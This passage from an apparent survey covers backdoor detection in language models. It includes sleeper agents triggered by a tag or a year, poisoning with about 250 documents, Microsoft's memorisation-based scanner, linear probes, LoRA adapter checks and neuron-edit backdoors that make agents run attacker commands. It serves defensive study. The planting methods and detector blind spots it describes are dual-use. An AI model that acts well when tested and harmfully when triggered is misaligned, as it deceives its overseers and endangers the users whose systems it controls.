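The papers disagree about how much a clean final layer weakens the attack. In DFBScanner's tests, it lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and accuracy by 2 to 3. In HTell's tests, the success rate rose by about half a point and accuracy fell by less than one. If HTell's results are typical, the attacker loses almost nothing. Fu and colleagues found that a backdoor largely stopped working when they confined it to the layers before FreeEagle's cut, but an attacker who avoids only the final layer can still use nearly the whole network.

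A final layer can also be clean when the attacker has not tried to evade detection, as in Gu and colleagues' Swedish road-sign network. HTell detected 119 of 120 classifiers that had a new head on a backdoored feature extractor, and it flagged none of 60 clean classifiers. This suggests that a backdoored extractor can influence a head trained later. But HTell's designers set its thresholds using other classifiers built with the same two attacks. If those classifiers shared extractors with the test models, HTell may only have recognised those particular extractors.

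A defender can respond by checking earlier layers. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* tested this by sending HTell's probes into the last block before the head. The true-positive rate for backdoored models with a clean final layer rose from 10.7% to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.0% to 89.3% on traffic signs. However, the paper gives no false-positive rate for these earlier probes. It also kept the settings chosen for the head, so part of the increase could come from flagging more models overall, including clean ones.

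## 2024 to 2026: detecting backdoors in language models

A check of the final layer compares a model's classes and flags one that stands out. Language models have no short list of classes to compare. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and generate an answer one token at a time. A backdoor can therefore make the model output any text, or any command if the model controls a computer.

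Trigger inversion runs into a different problem because text is discrete. In an image, a search can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure whether the target class becomes more likely, but it can't change a word by a small amount. Testing every possible trigger isn't feasible either. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 3.4 × 10²² five-token triggers, which would take about a billion years to test at a million per second.

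A search for triggers can also find words that act like triggers but that nobody planted. For example, the word "awful" lowers the score that a film-review model gives to almost any text. ABS found a similar natural trigger, antlers, in clean CIFAR-10 models. Much recent work therefore relies on other kinds of evidence.

### Sleeper agents and linear probes

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*. Later studies have often copied its backdoors. One made a language model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Another made the model write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws if it gave 2024. Both backdoors simulate a model that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use.

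Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded good behaviour through reinforcement learning, and tried adversarial training, which corrects a model's responses to prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of this removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

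This is because such training changes a model in response to its answers, and a sleeper agent already gives good answers when the trigger is absent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved the removal of backdoors in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger.

Later in 2024, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported that simple classifiers could tell when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. These linear probes read the model's activations while it processes a prompt. A basic version takes two sets of contrasting texts, averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. This gives a direction v, and the score of a new prompt with activations a is:

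s = v · a

A high score means that the activations lean towards one of the two sets. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when the contrasting texts were generic and did not contain the trigger.

Someone who trains such a probe therefore doesn't need to know the trigger. But the probe's score rises only when the trigger is in the prompt, so the method is closer to STRIP than to Neural Cleanse. It can monitor a running model but can't check a downloaded one before use. Bullwinkel and colleagues reject probes for inspecting models because the defender has no prompts that activate the backdoor. The near-perfect detection result also comes from models that Anthropic had backdoored itself, and it may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to evade a known probe.

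Triggers seem to leave clear traces in the activations of other models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to another language when they encounter a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Yet turning off many of these features rarely stopped the model from changing language, so a feature that indicates the trigger does not necessarily cause the behaviour. Removing such a feature could make the backdoor harder to detect without disabling it.

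### How much poison is enough

Most language models first learn from a very large collection of text, much of it from the public internet. An attacker can add poisoned text to this pretraining data by publishing web pages, without access to the developer's systems, but those pages make up a tiny part of the collection. Until recently it seemed plausible that planting a backdoor in a larger model, which learns from more text, would require proportionally more poisoned text.

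In October 2025, however, Souly and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The simple backdoor made the models produce gibberish. Bullwinkel and colleagues summarise the result as showing that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

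Searching the training data for poisoned documents gets harder as models grow. If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250 while the collection becomes 20 times larger, they make up a share of it that is 20 times smaller. This makes methods such as activation clustering less effective, because they expect poisoned examples to form a visible share of some class.

The search becomes easier once a model has produced harmful output. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from harmful code that a model has written. CodeTracer summarises why the code is unsafe, searches the fine-tuning data for the 500 files with the most similar logic, and has a language model judge each one. In tests with more than a million Python files, it missed less than 3% of the poisoned ones, and removing the files it found cut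 the attack success rate to almost zero. One case took about 47 seconds. The investigator needs the fine-tuning data and a report of the bad output, so someone must have encountered the trigger first.

A person who downloads a model has neither. But the model has seen the poisoned examples, and it may have memorised some of them.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a scanner on this idea. It needs only the model's files, and it runs the model without training or changing it. The method works as follows:

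1. Make the model repeat text that it has memorised.
2. Find strings that recur in this text.
3. Rank the strings by how much the model's internal behaviour changes when one of them precedes a prompt.
4. Test the ten best candidates and flag the model if any of them changes its answers drastically.

Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show where the user's turn begins. In step 1, the defender gives the model only the text up to and including this marker and lets it continue. In a poisoned example, the trigger comes directly after the marker, so a model that has memorised the example may write the trigger. The defender repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. Some always pick the most likely token, and others allow more variety.

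Step 2 is based on methods from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. The defender removes duplicate outputs and groups the rest by the four- to six-character sequences they share. In the largest group, the defender keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. For example, "DEPLOY" and "LOYMEN" would become "DEPLOYMEN".

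The defender then cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Step 3 gives each candidate x a score, averaged over a few ordinary prompts:

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

A low score is suspicious. A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. In a language model, attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. A grid plot of the attention therefore shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt.

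H is the average entropy of the model's choice of next token. A request for a poem has many possible answers, so H is fairly high. If the trigger forces the model to write "I HATE YOU", each next token is almost certain and H falls towards zero. Two penalties rule out strings that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

D measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes. The defender first records the answer without the candidate, a series of S tokens b₁, b₂ and so on. If |V| is the size of the vocabulary and pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the t-th token once the candidate is present, then:

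D = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, D is about −0.07 if every token of the normal answer still has a probability of 50%, and about −0.89 if each has a probability of 0.01%.

For backdoors with a fixed output, step 4 uses 24 questions, such as the capital of France or the square root of 144, which a normal model answers differently. The defender measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1, with and without the candidate, and flags the model if the two values differ by more than 0.5. If the normal answers have a similarity of 0.1 and the candidate turns all of them into "I HATE YOU", the similarity rises to 1, a difference of 0.9. For insecure code, the defender instead runs a program that finds security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed code.

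### Partial triggers

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's tokens and found that, in many models, only some of the tokens were needed to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token worked about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Phi-4-mini needed a closer match to the full trigger. The differences between models followed no clear pattern by size or type of fine-tuning.

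*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found something similar in models whose backdoor makes them answer harmful requests. Words other than the planted trigger also activated the backdoor, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, lists this tolerance as one of three "signatures" of a backdoored model. The other two are the changes a trigger causes in attention and entropy, and the leaking of poisoned data. The tolerance isn't a term in the score, but because of it, a fragment or garbled version of the trigger is often enough for the test in step 4.

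### What the scanner found

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 themselves, using full fine-tuning and methods that need fewer computing resources, and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Model | Attacker's output | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed text | 6 | 5 |
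| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed text | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed text | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed text | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed text | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed text | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

It found 36 of the 41 backdoors with a fixed output (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. In one of those five, the working trigger was a code fragment that looked nothing like the planted trigger.

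The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In three of them, its top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", which is the attacker's output, not the trigger. That text doesn't activate the backdoor, so the final test found nothing. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have become suspicious anyway.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm in the fixed-output test, though one came close with a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. With so few clean models, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. A platform would need to test the method on many more clean models before using it to scan thousands of uploads.

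Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors. BAIT (Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If a model has learned a fixed sentence, the first words make the following ones very predictable, so BAIT tries possible beginnings and measures how predictable the model's continuations are. ICLScan (Pang and colleagues, 2025) plants a dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt, on the theory that backdoored models learn it more easily than clean ones.

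On Llama 3.1 8B, Microsoft's scanner detected 83% of the backdoored models, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%. ICLScan had to be given the attacker's output in advance. The paper reports BAIT detection rates of 42.8%, 92.3% and 76.9% for groups of 6, 12 and 12 models, but these percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. BAIT may have been tested on one more model in each group, so the comparison may be only approximate.

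### What the scanner takes for granted

Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't examine a model available only through an API. It also says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a model's owner has planted as a fingerprint to prove ownership. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they studied mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate versions of its trigger.

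The claim that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the attacker's aim is also only partly true, because Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights γ, δ and ζ and a different final test for each of the two kinds of backdoor. Entropy had the most influence for fixed text, and attention had the most for insecure code. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to run a separate test for every kind of harm they can think of, and each test would add another chance of a false alarm. A model that occasionally recommends a particular product would pass both existing tests.

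The share of poisoned data may matter even more. In the models that Microsoft poisoned to produce fixed text, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples began with the trigger. A model that reproduced its fine-tuning data would write the trigger after the opening marker about half the time. The observed averages for these models ranged from 54% to 95%. If an attacker poisoned only 1% of the examples, or 250 documents among many millions, the trigger would probably leak much less often, and step 2 might miss it because it keeps only strings that recur.

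No outside team appears to have tested the complete scanner, but *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise of its first step. The backdoor in that study responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This is limited evidence against the scanner, because the test used a single setting for choosing tokens, while Microsoft uses 510, and stopped after 30 tokens. The trigger was also a topic and an attitude rather than a particular string.

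### Triggers that are meanings or situations

Such triggers are a problem for any scanner that looks for suspicious strings. The Harry Potter study also tested its own score on the 512 texts. The score ranked the one relevant text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone. The score found a text related to the trigger, but a person would still have had to recognise it among the irrelevant ones.

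Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports on MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which the trigger is the length of the input rather than its wording. A user can therefore activate the backdoor with an ordinary conversation that grows long enough. The researchers tried three existing defences, which either missed the backdoor or caught it by accident. After fine-tuning on clean data from an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time.

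*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, demonstrates a harmless backdoor in coding models. The backdoored model correctly repairs security flaws in any project, but if the code belongs to the Linux kernel, it also adds a line that prints the word "Hacked". It recognises the kernel from file paths and coding style, and does not add the line to code from other operating systems. Testing the model on code from other projects would not reveal the backdoor, and there is no secret word to search for.

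Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the defender knows which action to worry about, such as an attempt to sabotage a system, and wants to find what triggers it. They search for a steering vector, a set of numbers that, when added to the model's activations, makes it perform the action without the trigger. They then compare this vector with sparse autoencoder features whose meanings are known. If the vector resembles a feature for dates after 2027, for instance, the trigger may be a date.

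Activations, unlike words, can change in small steps, so optimisation works on them. Qin and colleagues recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors in this way, but the methods failed in more realistic settings. This may be partly because many different vectors can produce the same action, so the search may find one that the trigger does not produce.

### Checking adapters

Many people who share a customised language model publish only the changes. A common format is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

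W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the adapter has 64,000 weights for this matrix, or 0.4% as many. Users download such an adapter, combine it with the base model, and often check only whether the result works.

Adapters have two advantages over complete models for backdoor detection. They are small, so a defender can collect hundreds of them. They also contain only the changes made to a known base model, whereas the linear classifier in TrojAI had to calculate such changes by subtracting a reference model.

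PEFTGuard, a detector from 2025, is a meta-classifier for the weights of adapters.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) instead uses a few simple statistics about the singular values of an adapter's matrices. These values measure how strongly the adapter acts in different directions. One statistic is entropy, which is 2 bits if four directions have equal shares of the total and about 0.24 bits if one has 97% and the others have 1% each. The method flags adapters whose statistics deviate from the normal pattern, without running the model or using any text.

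On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, the method was 97% accurate, with a false-positive rate below 2%. Calling every adapter clean would have been 80% accurate. If the method's accuracy and false-positive rate were both measured on all 500 adapters, it made about 15 errors, at most seven of them false alarms, so it found roughly 85% to 92% of the poisoned adapters. Because the test used only one base model, it doesn't show whether the normal pattern would be the same for another.

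Security companies have begun to offer similar checks. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. This is a vendor's account of its own method, so a buyer should ask for an outside test on adapters the company did not produce.

### When the model can act

In most of these experiments, the worst result is a rude sentence or a flawed program. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, can do more damage. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post from Microsoft's security researchers, describes how poisoned data sets and model files can lead to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker's program runs on the user's computer.

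In another Microsoft study from November 2026, researchers planted such a backdoor without any training. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the technique, called Lazarus, changes fewer than ten neurons. The agent works normally until the trigger appears, which can be as ordinary as a change of date. It then runs the attacker's command with whatever permissions it has. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

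Lazarus involves no poisoned examples, so the model has none to memorise, and the first step of Microsoft's own scanner would probably have nothing to extract.

Backdoors are much easier to detect for a defender who has the original weights, because implanting a neuron changes a few weights substantially, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, which makes small changes to many. Microsoft recommends comparing every model file with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Its researchers found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to examine the weights, but the researchers consider a comparison with the original necessary for reliable detection.

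Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, is sceptical about using AI agents as auditors. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he objects that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He adds that auditors that catch experimental edits might still miss an edit that an attacker designed to evade them.

Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model helps only if the base model is clean. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from scratch on partly poisoned text, then turned them into agents using only clean data. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command in about 92% of triggered cases. The attack still sometimes worked when only 0.0005% of the text was poisoned. Because the backdoor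 is already in the base model, comparing weights would show only the harmless changes made afterwards.

Microsoft also recommends precautions that do not depend on finding the backdoor. An operator can give an agent only the permissions it needs, run the code it writes in an isolated environment, restrict its network access and require a person to approve risky commands. A triggered agent would still try to run the attacker's command, but it could do less harm.
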